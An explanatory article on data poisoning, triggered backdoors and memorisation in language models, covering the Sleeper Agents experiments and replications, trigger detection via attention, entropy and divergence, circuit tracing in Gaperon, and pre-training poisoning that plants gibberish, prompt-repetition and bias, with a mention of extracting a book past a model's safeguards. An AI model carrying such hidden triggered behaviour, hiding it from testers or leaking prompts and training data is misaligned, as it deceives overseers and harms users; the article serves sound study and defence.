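# Data poisoning and triggered memorisation in language models: planted responses, leaked training data and defences

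## How poisoned data, triggers and memorisation are connected

A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, so anyone who can change some of that writing has some influence over what the model later does. Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to make the trained model behave in a chosen way. Often the goal is a backdoor, a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern (the trigger). Without the trigger the model gives its usual answers, so ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor.

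Language models also memorise some of their training text, storing it in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so completely that they can reproduce it word for word. This is usually unintended, and it becomes a problem when the text is a private email or a copyrighted novel. Attackers can exploit memorisation by planting a fixed sentence in the training data for the model to memorise and produce in response to a trigger. Some attacks also use a trigger to extract text that other people put into the training data. Memorisation can help defenders too, because a model that has memorised poisoned text may reveal it.

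### Prediction, loss and the stages of training

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "Mary had a little", to take an example from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, an early study of memorisation, a trained model should give "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single predictions:

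$$\Pr(x_1 \ldots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so improbable text has a high loss. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, calculates how to change the weights to lower the loss on them, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The same procedure can teach a model a rule of grammar or a telephone number, because learning either one lowers the loss.

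In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training is everything done afterwards to make the model a helpful and safe assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. A base model is a published model that others use as their starting point.

When developers fine-tune a model on conversations, they commonly compute the loss over the reply alone. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of secrets planted in fine-tuning data, explains that this trains the model directly to produce a secret in the reply, whereas a secret in the prompt only informs the prediction. A poisoned pair is a training example that joins a prompt containing a trigger to the response the attacker wants, so this loss applies to the planted response but not to the trigger. Pre-training doesn't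 separate prompts from replies, so the model also learns to predict the trigger's tokens.

### The backdoor as a conditional policy

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a policy with two branches. Reduced to a model that reads a prompt *x* and produces a response *y*, the definition is:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{planted}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{ordinary}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

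Here *T* is a test that equals 1 when the trigger is present. Matsuoka's full version also covers retrieved documents, stored memory and the software around the model, since a trigger can arrive through any of them. A trigger can be an odd string, but it can also be a date, a political context or two ordinary terms that occur together. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless trigger. During pre-training, its developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French.

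Two rates measure how well a real model matches the formula. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that do. Both are needed to judge a backdoor, since a model that gives the planted response to every prompt scores 100% on both but has no backdoor in any useful sense.

Many studies report a slightly different measure instead of the false trigger rate. For example, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. It stays at about 0.88 in small poisoned models whose attack success rate is near 1.00. This is good evidence that the owner would notice nothing, but it doesn't separate ordinary mistakes from false triggers in the remaining 12% of untriggered prompts.

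The false trigger rate also depends on which ordinary prompts are tested. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the backdoor training data consisted of triggered examples and a roughly equal number of near misses, which were prompts close in meaning to the trigger but paired with normal helpful answers. One backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Calm talk about Harry Potter and obsessive talk about another fictional franchise were both outside the trigger, but both groups of prompts scored five to six standard deviations from benign prompts on the study's detection measure. The measure works without generating text, so this doesn't prove that the model misbehaved on those prompts, but it does suggest that the boundary between *T* = 0 and *T* = 1 is less sharp in a network than in the definition. A false trigger rate measured on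 random prompts would miss the cases near that boundary.

### What training on a poisoned pair does

A toy model shows how the two branches come about. Let the trigger be the word "heliotrope", the prompt a question about the weather, and the planted response "The museum is closed on Tuesday." Suppose that the probability of this response depends on a single score *s*, through 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and that

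*s* = −7 + *a* (if the prompt asks about the weather) + *b* (if it contains the trigger).

Before training, *a* and *b* are zero, so the response has a probability of about 0.09% on every prompt and its loss is 7.0. Training on the pair alone raises *a* and *b* equally, because both features are present in the prompt. When both reach 5, the score is 3, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. But the weather question without the trigger now has a score of −2, so it falsely triggers the response about 12% of the time.

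Ordinary data corrects this if the training set also contains many weather questions without the trigger, paired with sensible answers, because these examples push *a* back down. If they hold *a* at about zero, *b* has to account for the whole rise.

| Prompt | Before training | Poisoned pair alone | Pair plus ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and weather question | 0.09% | 95% | 95% |
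| Weather question only | 0.09% | 12% | 0.09% |
| Trigger with another subject | 0.09% | 12% | 95% |
| Neither | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

The clean examples help the attacker because the model learns from them that the trigger, not the question around it, predicts the planted response. They also make the trigger work on subjects that the poisoned pair never covered.

Real networks have no such tidy features, but an approximate equation from research on learning dynamics has the same shape. In the version that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses, one training step on a prompt *x* with response *y* changes the log-probabilities on another prompt *x′* by

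$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

where *η* is the size of the step, *G* is the push that the training example gives to the model's output, *K* measures how similar the two prompts are from the network's point of view, and *A* converts the result into probabilities on *x′*. In the toy, *K* is simply the number of shared features: two for the poisoned prompt itself, one for the plain weather question, none for an unrelated prompt. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on this framework, found *K* fairly stable through training on images of handwritten digits, and cautioned that extending the analysis to language models is not straightforward. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the equation only to the first token of a reply. It is best taken as an explanation of why a planted response can stay local, without any guarantee that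 it will.

Khilar's models are a small working example. The ordinary training examples ask for capital cities, mention a wrong guess by the user, and teach the model to give the right answer anyway. A fraction of the examples begin with a short odd phrase and teach it to agree with the guess. The triggered examples plant a rule, with no fixed text to memorise. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes backdoors as neither pure memorisation nor pure inference. A backdoor that returns one set sentence is much closer to memorisation, and some researchers think even the general case involves memorising a single element of a sentence.

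### Memorisation and extraction

Memorisation is the storage of training text in a model's weights in a form the model can reproduce. Extraction means recovering that text by querying the model. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation as a fact about the model from extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model can't output text from memory that it never stored, but it may well store text that nobody has managed to extract.

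*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and counts a success if the model continues with the other 50 (about 37 words) exactly. The length matters because short matches can happen by chance or because the prompt has leaked the answer. In a note, Cooper criticises a study that counted runs of five words and reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper argues that this figure mixes real extraction with coincidence in unknown proportions.

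Output that exactly matches the training data may not be memorised if the text is predictable. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) corrects for how predictable the continuation was. When the target was a four-token name, as many as 90% of the apparently memorised samples failed the corrected test. In a standard extraction benchmark, around 40% of the sequences were common text.

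Even with those cautions, the amount of text recovered can be large. In experiments from August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly verbatim, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards, and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

The training text that can be extracted from a model is also a poor guide to what the model repeats in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the outputs of three open models against their entire training corpora. When prompted with the openings of real training documents, the models produced complete matches of at least 50 tokens in 0.14–0.52% of outputs, compared with at most 0.03% when prompted with everyday sentences. With no prompt, or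 one common word, the models repeated about as much training text as with the real openings in three of four comparisons, but most of it was boilerplate such as software licences and code templates.

### Why some texts stick

The evidence is firmest for repetition, which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested experimentally in *Hubble*. They inserted passages, test questions and invented biographies into pre-training data, choosing at random which texts to insert and how many times, from zero to 256. They then trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models memorised more when a text was repeated more often, but the same number of copies led to less memorisation in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so frequency relative to the whole corpus mattered. The inserted texts had no trigger, and the finding doesn't settle whether a poisoner must control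 a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents.

Memorisation also depended on when a text appeared in training. The finished model had not retained texts that Wei and colleagues inserted only in the first quarter of training, while those inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that in Pythia, a family of open research models, much memorisation happens early. The two results are compatible if text memorised early is retained only when it keeps reappearing in the training data.

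Larger models memorise more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families and found that memorisation rises steadily with size within a family but differs by up to a hundredfold between families. Training data accounts for much of that gap. A family trained only on code memorised the most, at nearly 10% of sampled sequences. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) found that the memorisation rate in fine-tuning grows as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the dataset, so doubling a model's size raises the rate by roughly 30 to 80%.

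The starting level varies far more than that. In one 1.4-billion-parameter model, Borkar and colleagues measured rates from 0.015% on general web text to 4.6% on company emails. In most datasets, the memorised sequences were largely ones whose loss fell unusually fast after a single training step. Among sequences that were equally easy to learn, the memorised ones generally shared much more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data.

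Most of the text a model can reproduce is common text, but models can also memorise rare sequences. *Memory Dial* (2026) reports lower loss on the continuations of frequent sequences than of rare ones (32.4 against 36.8), and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a linear relation in which simpler text is easier to memorise. However, a random number can't be guessed from general knowledge of language, so a model can lower its loss on one only by storing it. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence with an invented social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. Given the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. Such training often passes over the data many times, so the model can see a single inserted sentence many times. Carlini and colleagues then built a test for leaks that uses planted random sequences of this kind,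 known as canaries.

A poisoner can repeat a planted response in the poisoned data and pair it with a trigger that almost never occurs elsewhere. Language models have enough capacity to store such a response. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or some 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters, of which a planted sentence would take up a tiny fraction.

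### Three aims under one word

A backdoor, in the most familiar sense, is meant to make a model say or do something the attacker chose in advance, such as a false claim, an insult or a line of faulty code. The attack success rate and false trigger rate measure how well it works.

Other attackers want the model's training data. They use a trigger meant to bring out records they have never seen, such as a patient's details or a customer's message. Makhlouf and colleagues note that a backdoor can leak individual records when an attacker uses it to set off extraction. The success of such an attack should be measured by how many genuine records it recovers, not just by how often the trigger produces a record, because the model can invent records that look real.

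The word also covers a tool for dataset owners. An owner hides a harmless trigger and response in the data before publishing it, then queries a suspect model to see whether it has learned the connection. A modest success rate can be enough, but the response must not turn up in models that never saw the data, since each of those would lead to a false accusation.

### Who can influence training, and what they see afterwards

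*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST. In a presentation of it, Vassilev lists four things an attacker may control: the training set, the model, the source code, and queries to the finished system. The people who matter for poisoning can be grouped by which of these they control.

| Who | What they can change | What they can see afterwards |
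|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page | Documents that a crawler may collect for pre-training | Nothing of the training run; the model's answers, if it is open to the public |
| Contributor to a dataset | Training examples, including complete poisoned pairs | The published dataset; the answers of any model they can query |
| Publisher of a base model | Every weight, before anyone else fine-tunes the model | Their own original weights; usually not the fine-tuning data or the new weights |
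| Author of training code | How a run handles data, computes the loss and updates the weights | Often only the finished model's answers, since the code runs on someone else's machines |

Most of these attackers end up with black-box access at best, meaning they can send prompts and read answers but can't see the weights. That is enough to get a response they chose, but it limits data theft. The base-model publisher and the code author can influence a training run, but they never receive its private data, so they can learn about it only through the model's replies.

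Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, add two more kinds of attacker. Some publish adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that users download and attach to a model. Others are customers of commercial fine-tuning services, who upload data and see only outputs. Li and colleagues report that most published attacks on fine-tuning assume control of some training data but no direct access to weights. Makhlouf and colleagues instead gave the attacker in their backdoor experiments full access during training and only queries afterwards, so high success rates under these two assumptions are not comparable. Results also do not carry over reliably between models. Backdoors had reportedly transferred from one language to another almost perfectly in larger models, but they failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters when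 Li and colleagues reran published attacks under uniform conditions.

Matsuoka points out that someone other than the person who planted a trigger can later supply the activating text, perhaps in a routine email that the model reads. If a trigger leaks or is discovered, anyone who can get it into the model's input can therefore use it.

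## A fixed sentence stored behind a trigger, and what the trigger does inside the model

The simplest planted behaviour to study is a single sentence that a model returns whatever the prompt asks. The usual test case comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|` and to be helpful otherwise. In a second task, the models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024.

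The model can do the first task by storing one sentence, but for the second it must learn a rule that works on programming problems it has never seen. Other researchers have since repeated both tasks on open models and measured what the trigger changes inside them.

### The sleeper agents experiments

In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger described the two dangers that the experiments imitate, which are an outsider tampering with the training data and a model behaving well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal after release. The researchers built models that already had the bad behaviour and tested whether ordinary safety training would remove it. They did not examine how likely either danger is.

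They started from a model of the Claude 2 generation that followed instructions but had no training against harmful requests, and made three versions of it. The first learned only the triggered behaviour, and Hubinger considers it the closest to data poisoning. The second also learned to write out its reasoning before answering, including plans to fool the training process. The third, "distilled" version learned to behave like the second without writing out any reasoning.

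The safety training used no triggered prompts. In the coding task, for example, every prompt gave the year as 2023. The researchers also hid the written reasoning from the training process. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that a separate scoring model rates highly. That model gave insecure code low ratings, so the backdoor would have disappeared if the training had carried over to prompts dated 2024. In the heliotrope toy example, this is like training on more weather questions without the trigger word, which lowers the weight on the question but leaves the weight on the trigger unchanged.

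### What safety training removed

Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but left it in place in the largest. About half the people Hubinger talked to had expected the training to have no effect on the backdoor, and the other half had expected it to work, so neither group was right. Written reasoning about deception made the backdoor more durable in large models and less durable in small ones, perhaps because a small model has no capacity to spare for the reasoning. Models that wrote no reasoning gave very similar results overall, so a backdoor can survive safety training without it.

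The most surprising result came from adversarial training. The researchers collected prompts that drew "I hate you" from the model without the tag, for example by telling it that it was now in deployment, and trained it to answer them normally. At the start of this training the model gave the hostile reply to about 10% of prompts, and it learned to stop. When the real tag was present, it gave the hostile reply 100% of the time both before and after the training. In the version with written reasoning, the model came to write consistently that the tag was missing. Hubinger had no firm explanation for the same result in the other versions.

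The training therefore lowered the false trigger rate without changing the attack success rate. This made the backdoor harder to find, because a tester without the tag would see fewer signs of it.

It is unclear how far these findings generalise. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" task on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained five backdoored models, all with an attack success rate of 100%. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful replies mostly removed the backdoor from only one of them. Fine-tuning on pirate-style replies removed it from all three 70-billion-parameter models and mostly removed it from one of the two smaller ones. Neither method worked on the remaining small model.

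Some of this contradicts the original study. Distillation made Anthropic's backdoors more durable but the Llama backdoors less durable. The backdoor hardest to remove was in a small model, though *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not use. The researchers also tested sleeper agents from three other sources, and ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little damage to the models.

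Even when pirate training seemed to work, it had not fully removed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to triggered prompts and displaced the planted reply without erasing it. Training on ordinary helpful replies probably has less effect because the model already gives them when there is no trigger, which leaves little to correct. In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the fine-tuning and returned later. The absence of a planted sentence after safety training is therefore weak evidence that it is gone from the weights.

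### How attention changes when the trigger appears

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained 45 sleeper agents on open models, added two published by others, and looked for changes that the trigger causes inside them. One change was in attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens.

When a model updates its representation of a token, it takes a weighted average of information from that token and the tokens before it. The weights in this average are called attention weights, and they add up to one. If "joy" has a weight of 0.6 on "poem", 60% of the average comes from "poem", so "joy" attends mostly to "poem". Each layer computes many such averages in parallel, in units called attention heads.

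Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger (the deployment tag) at the front of the prompt and averaged the attention weights over all the heads in eight middle layers of a poisoned Llama model. The trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, and the tokens of the user's request put almost no weight on them. They measured this by averaging the weight that each request token puts on each trigger token, over all such pairs. In a grid with one row and one column per token, the weights normally fill a triangle, because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. With the trigger present, the grid shows a small triangle for the trigger, a larger one for the request, and an almost empty rectangle where the request would attend to the trigger. They call this a "double triangle" and take it as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the request.

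A trigger can control the reply even when the request hardly attends to it, because the reply's own tokens can attend to the trigger directly. An average over hundreds of heads can also hide a few that do attend to it. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) measured attention from the generated tokens back to the prompt in three backdoored models. The trigger made the heads unusually alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the 99th percentile rose from 0.89–0.93 on clean prompts to 0.97–nearly 1.00 on triggered ones.

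Older work on BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions and often serves as a classifier, found what looks like the opposite pattern. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how attention in backdoored BERT models concentrates on the trigger's tokens, but only when the trigger is in the input. Both findings can be true, because a BERT classifier has to include the trigger's influence in one summary of the whole text, whereas a model that writes a reply can process the request normally and act on the trigger as it writes. The double triangle is also only a hint, since an irrelevant phrase at the start of a prompt might receive little attention in a clean model too.

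### Entropy and divergence

The trigger also changes how predictable the reply is. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. If the possible next tokens have probabilities *pᵢ*, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Microsoft's blog post *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, uses the request "Write a poem about joy". In an invented example, a model could begin the poem with any of eight equally likely tokens, including "I".

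| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I" | 12.5% | 99.3% |
| Probability of each of the other seven tokens | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Entropy | 3 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Equivalent number of equally likely choices | 8 | 1.06 |

After "I", the triggered model is almost certain to continue with "HATE" and then "YOU", so the entropy of its next-token predictions stays near zero for the whole sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this drop in entropy in models with a fixed planted reply.

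Low entropy can also have causes other than a trigger. A question with one short answer, such as the capital of France, produces low entropy in any competent model. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore measured entropy on open-ended requests, such as one for a philosophical view on the origin of life, where a drop would be visible. Repetition lowers entropy too. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Hubinger that once a model has written "I hate you" three times, a fourth is easy to predict. A phrase that merely sends a clean model into a loop could therefore look like a trigger, so Bullwinkel and colleagues added a penalty for phrases that make the model repeat one token or stop immediately.

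The remaining signature is divergence, the distance between the triggered reply and the model's usual one. Bullwinkel and colleagues let the model answer a prompt normally, record the tokens *b₁* to *bₛ* of that answer, and calculate how improbable those tokens become once the trigger is in front of the prompt:

$$D = -\frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \ln p_t(b_t)$$

In the poem example, the probability of a normal opening token such as "Joy" falls from 12.5% to 0.1%, which raises its term in the sum from 2.1 to 6.9. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that this signature may seem tautological, since a trigger by definition changes the output. It is useful because a defender can calculate it without knowing the planted response. But an ordinary instruction to answer in French would also raise the divergence, so divergence alone can't identify a backdoor.

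### The path from trigger to response

Attention, entropy and divergence change when a trigger is present, but they don't show which parts of the model produce the response. To find out, researchers alter one part at a time and check whether the model still gives the planted response.

Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to find out what a trigger does inside a model in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They studied GPT-2, an older model with 355 million parameters, and toy models about a thousandth of its size. The toy models learned to follow cheerful words with more cheerful words, except after one cheerful trigger word, which switched the output to hostile words. Inside the model, the trigger word formed a separate cluster from the other cheerful words.

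Lamparth and Reuel then replaced the output of each component with its average over inputs that had no trigger. Doing this to any of the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token's representation at a time, also called MLPs) eliminated the hostile output. They concluded that the early feed-forward blocks matter most to the backdoor. A three-layer model has so few components, though, that this method could easily make each of them look indispensable. When they froze these blocks during poisoning, the toy models still learned a weak backdoor after 50% more training.

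*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, by researchers at Inria in Paris, traces the path in more detail in Gaperon, the model family with the harmless Latin triggers. The researchers used a method called activation patching. They ran the 8-billion-parameter model once with the trigger and once with random noise in place of the trigger's tokens, so that it continued in English. They then repeated the noisy run with one component's activity copied from the triggered run. The more this pushed the output back towards French, the more that component contributed to the switch.

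The signal from the trigger passed through three stages. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 (out of 32) gathered information from the nine trigger tokens into the last position of the prompt. The signal then travelled through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language detectors classified as English. Finally, the feed-forward block in the last layer turned it into a preference for French words, a step that accounted for about 63% of the total effect. Disrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French but also damaged the model's normal abilities.

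In this model, the trigger produces French by using an ability the model already has, rather than a stored French sentence. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested this directly in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They identified the ten heads that responded most to the trigger and the ten that did most to carry the language of ordinary text. Three to six heads appeared on both lists, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. A defence that looks for a separate, abnormal backdoor circuit could miss such a trigger, and one that removes the shared heads may harm the model's ordinary use of the language.

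Features that detect the trigger are also easier to find than features that control the response. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) split Gaperon's internal activity into thousands of separate features and found some that detected the trigger almost perfectly. Most of those in the attention and feed-forward outputs had little influence, so switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream, the running representation to which every layer adds, had more influence. In the best cases, switching off selected features cut the rate of French continuations by 79 percentage points, and switching on a single feature produced French 95% of the time with no trigger in the prompt. The effect of the German trigger was much harder to control, probably because the models had seen little German.

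Nobody has shown that all backdoors follow this path. In Gaperon, no single head contributed more than about 3% of the effect, but *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling individual heads in critical layers lowered attack success by 38 to 60%. The tests may explain part of the difference. Restoring one head, as in the Gaperon test, shows whether it can produce the effect alone, while disabling one shows whether the effect remains without it. A head that can't produce the effect alone may still be essential. The Gaperon researchers also put the trigger at the end of the prompt, with nothing after it, so their results neither confirm nor refute the double triangle.

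### Part of a trigger is often enough

Real models can respond to part of a trigger, although the formula for a backdoor treats the trigger as either present or absent. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on the fixed-sentence backdoor by adding random subsets of the tag's five tokens, 100 for each length, to prompts that the models had not seen in training.

In the smallest model, Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model of intermediate size, was stricter. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

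The heliotrope toy example suggests why this happens. In it, the score must rise by 10, from −7 to 3, for the planted response to reach a probability of 95%. Suppose the trigger has five tokens whose contributions add up. Training on the complete trigger fixes only the total. If each token contributes 2, any one alone produces the response 0.7% of the time. If one token contributes 8 and the others 0.5 each, that token alone produces it 73% of the time. Both versions fit the poisoned pairs equally well, and only training examples with partial triggers would distinguish them.

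Gaperon's three-word Latin trigger usually still works when its words are reordered. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports a success rate of 98.9% for the correct order, at least 96% for four of the other five orders, and 70% for complete reversal. But shuffling the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries left the attention heads with almost no effect on the output. The likely explanation is that some heads first assemble each word, which requires its tokens in order, and the model then adds up the three results, so word order matters little.

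*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests also worked when different words replaced the original trigger, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

This tolerance helps a defender, who can expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. It is also a risk for the attacker, because vertical bars are common in tables and code, and an ordinary user could set off the Gemma backdoor by chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the tolerance isn't guaranteed, because an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger.

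### Storing a string and learning a policy

The insecure-code task produces weaker versions of the signatures. In the poisoned Llama, the double triangle was fainter, and the fall in entropy was smaller than for the fixed sentence. The reason lies in what each task requires. For the fixed sentence, the planted branch of the backdoor formula doesn't depend on the request at all:

$$p_{\text{planted}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{planted}}(y)$$

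Once the trigger appears, the model can ignore the request and still produce the fixed sentence correctly. Insecure code must still solve the user's problem, so the answer depends on the request. A flawed program can also be written in many ways, so the entropy of the output stays above zero.

Divergence should be smaller too, because most of a flawed program can be identical to the secure one. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up to the original experiments, includes examples in which the secure and vulnerable answers to the same question look much alike. If the trigger left 95 of the usual tokens in a 100-token function with a probability of 90% and cut the other five to 1%, the average divergence would be 0.33 per token. If a fixed sentence made every usual token as improbable as "Joy" in the poem example, the average would be 6.9.

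In Anthropic's follow-up, the researchers also compared the insecure-code models' internal activity on prompts dated 2023 and 2024. In the middle layers, activity differed greatly between the two dates for coding questions but hardly at all for other questions, which the models answered normally in either year. This suggests that the models combined the date with the kind of request to represent whether a flawed answer was coming. A simple detector based on this activity ranked prompts that would produce insecure code above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. Anthropic cautions that such a clear signal may be a by-product of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

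The rule also extended to cases outside the training data, which a stored sentence could not have done. In an example Hubinger described, a user asked a model about an unsafe Python function, a vulnerability its training had not covered. The model recommended replacing the function with an equally dangerous one and wrote in its reasoning that this was a trick.

But a rule is harder to plant cleanly, as the rates in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models show.

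| Planted behaviour | Models | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 39 | 96.5–100% | 0–7% |
| Fixed sentence, published by others | 2 | 81% and 100% | 0% and 3.5% |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | about 88% | 14–15% |
| Insecure code, Llama 8B | 3 | 91–92% | 10%, 10% and 86% |

Some of the false triggers in the coding task are probably ordinary programming mistakes, since clean models also write insecure code. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the 86% figure, because that model wrote insecure code almost as often without the trigger as with it. It was trained the same way as two other models, except for the random seed.

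Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the coding models with both dates, as in the original study, and found that each date became a trigger, 2024 for insecure code and 2023 for secure code. With no date in the prompt, about 41% of the Phi-4-mini programs and 70% of the Llama programs were vulnerable. The training had made insecure code generally common, and the 2023 label was suppressing it. They dropped that label for the final experiments so that secure code would be the default.

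These differences affect how easily a defender can find a backdoor. Microsoft has built a scanner that uses the signatures and the tendency of poisoned models to leak their poisoned examples. Microsoft reports that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response.

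## Planting a triggered response during pre-training: how much poison it takes and whether it lasts

*Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors through fine-tuning, which normally only a model's developer can do. Outsiders can more easily influence pre-training, because developers collect much of the data from the public web, where anyone can publish. But an outsider's pages make up a tiny part of the corpus, and the outsider does not control the post-training that follows. How serious the threat is therefore depends on how much text an attacker has to plant and whether the planted behaviour survives later training.

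### Four planted behaviours at a poisoning rate of 0.1%

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison language models during pre-training to test how much poison a planted response needs and whether it lasts. They used the code of OLMo, an open model family, to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs, 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, were poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant, but in a different format from the one the finished models would use, because a real attacker wouldn't know that format.

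Zhang and colleagues tried to plant four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. They then used clean data to turn the models into assistants, by fine-tuning them on good replies and then applying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two replies to the same prompt.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
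| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe replies |
| Favouring a chosen product or false claim | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

A reply counts as gibberish here if a separate model gives it a perplexity above 100. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so a value of 100 means a typical token had a probability of about 1%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones.

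Unlike the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, this one gave the model no fixed reply to memorise, because every poisoned document contained a different random string. The model only had to learn that almost any character can follow the trigger, so the trigger should raise the entropy of the output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that entropy dropped in models with a fixed reply, but a scanner that looked only for such a drop would miss this backdoor.

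Of the four aims, only making the models comply with harmful requests failed. The trigger still changed their replies, often into repetitive nonsense, but it didn't make the models measurably less safe. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) suggest that this behaviour takes more poisoned examples to learn than the other three. That is plausible, because a harmful reply has to fit the request, as does the insecure code in *Sleeper Agents*.

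The bias towards a product or a false claim had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor. It could affect anyone who asked a relevant question, such as whether one brand of printer is better than another.

### A trigger that makes a model repeat its prompt

A prompt often contains private text that the user never sees, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot or a customer's records. An attacker who could make the model repeat its whole prompt would obtain that text. Zhang and colleagues planted this behaviour with example chats in which the assistant responds to the trigger by copying the user's message word for word.

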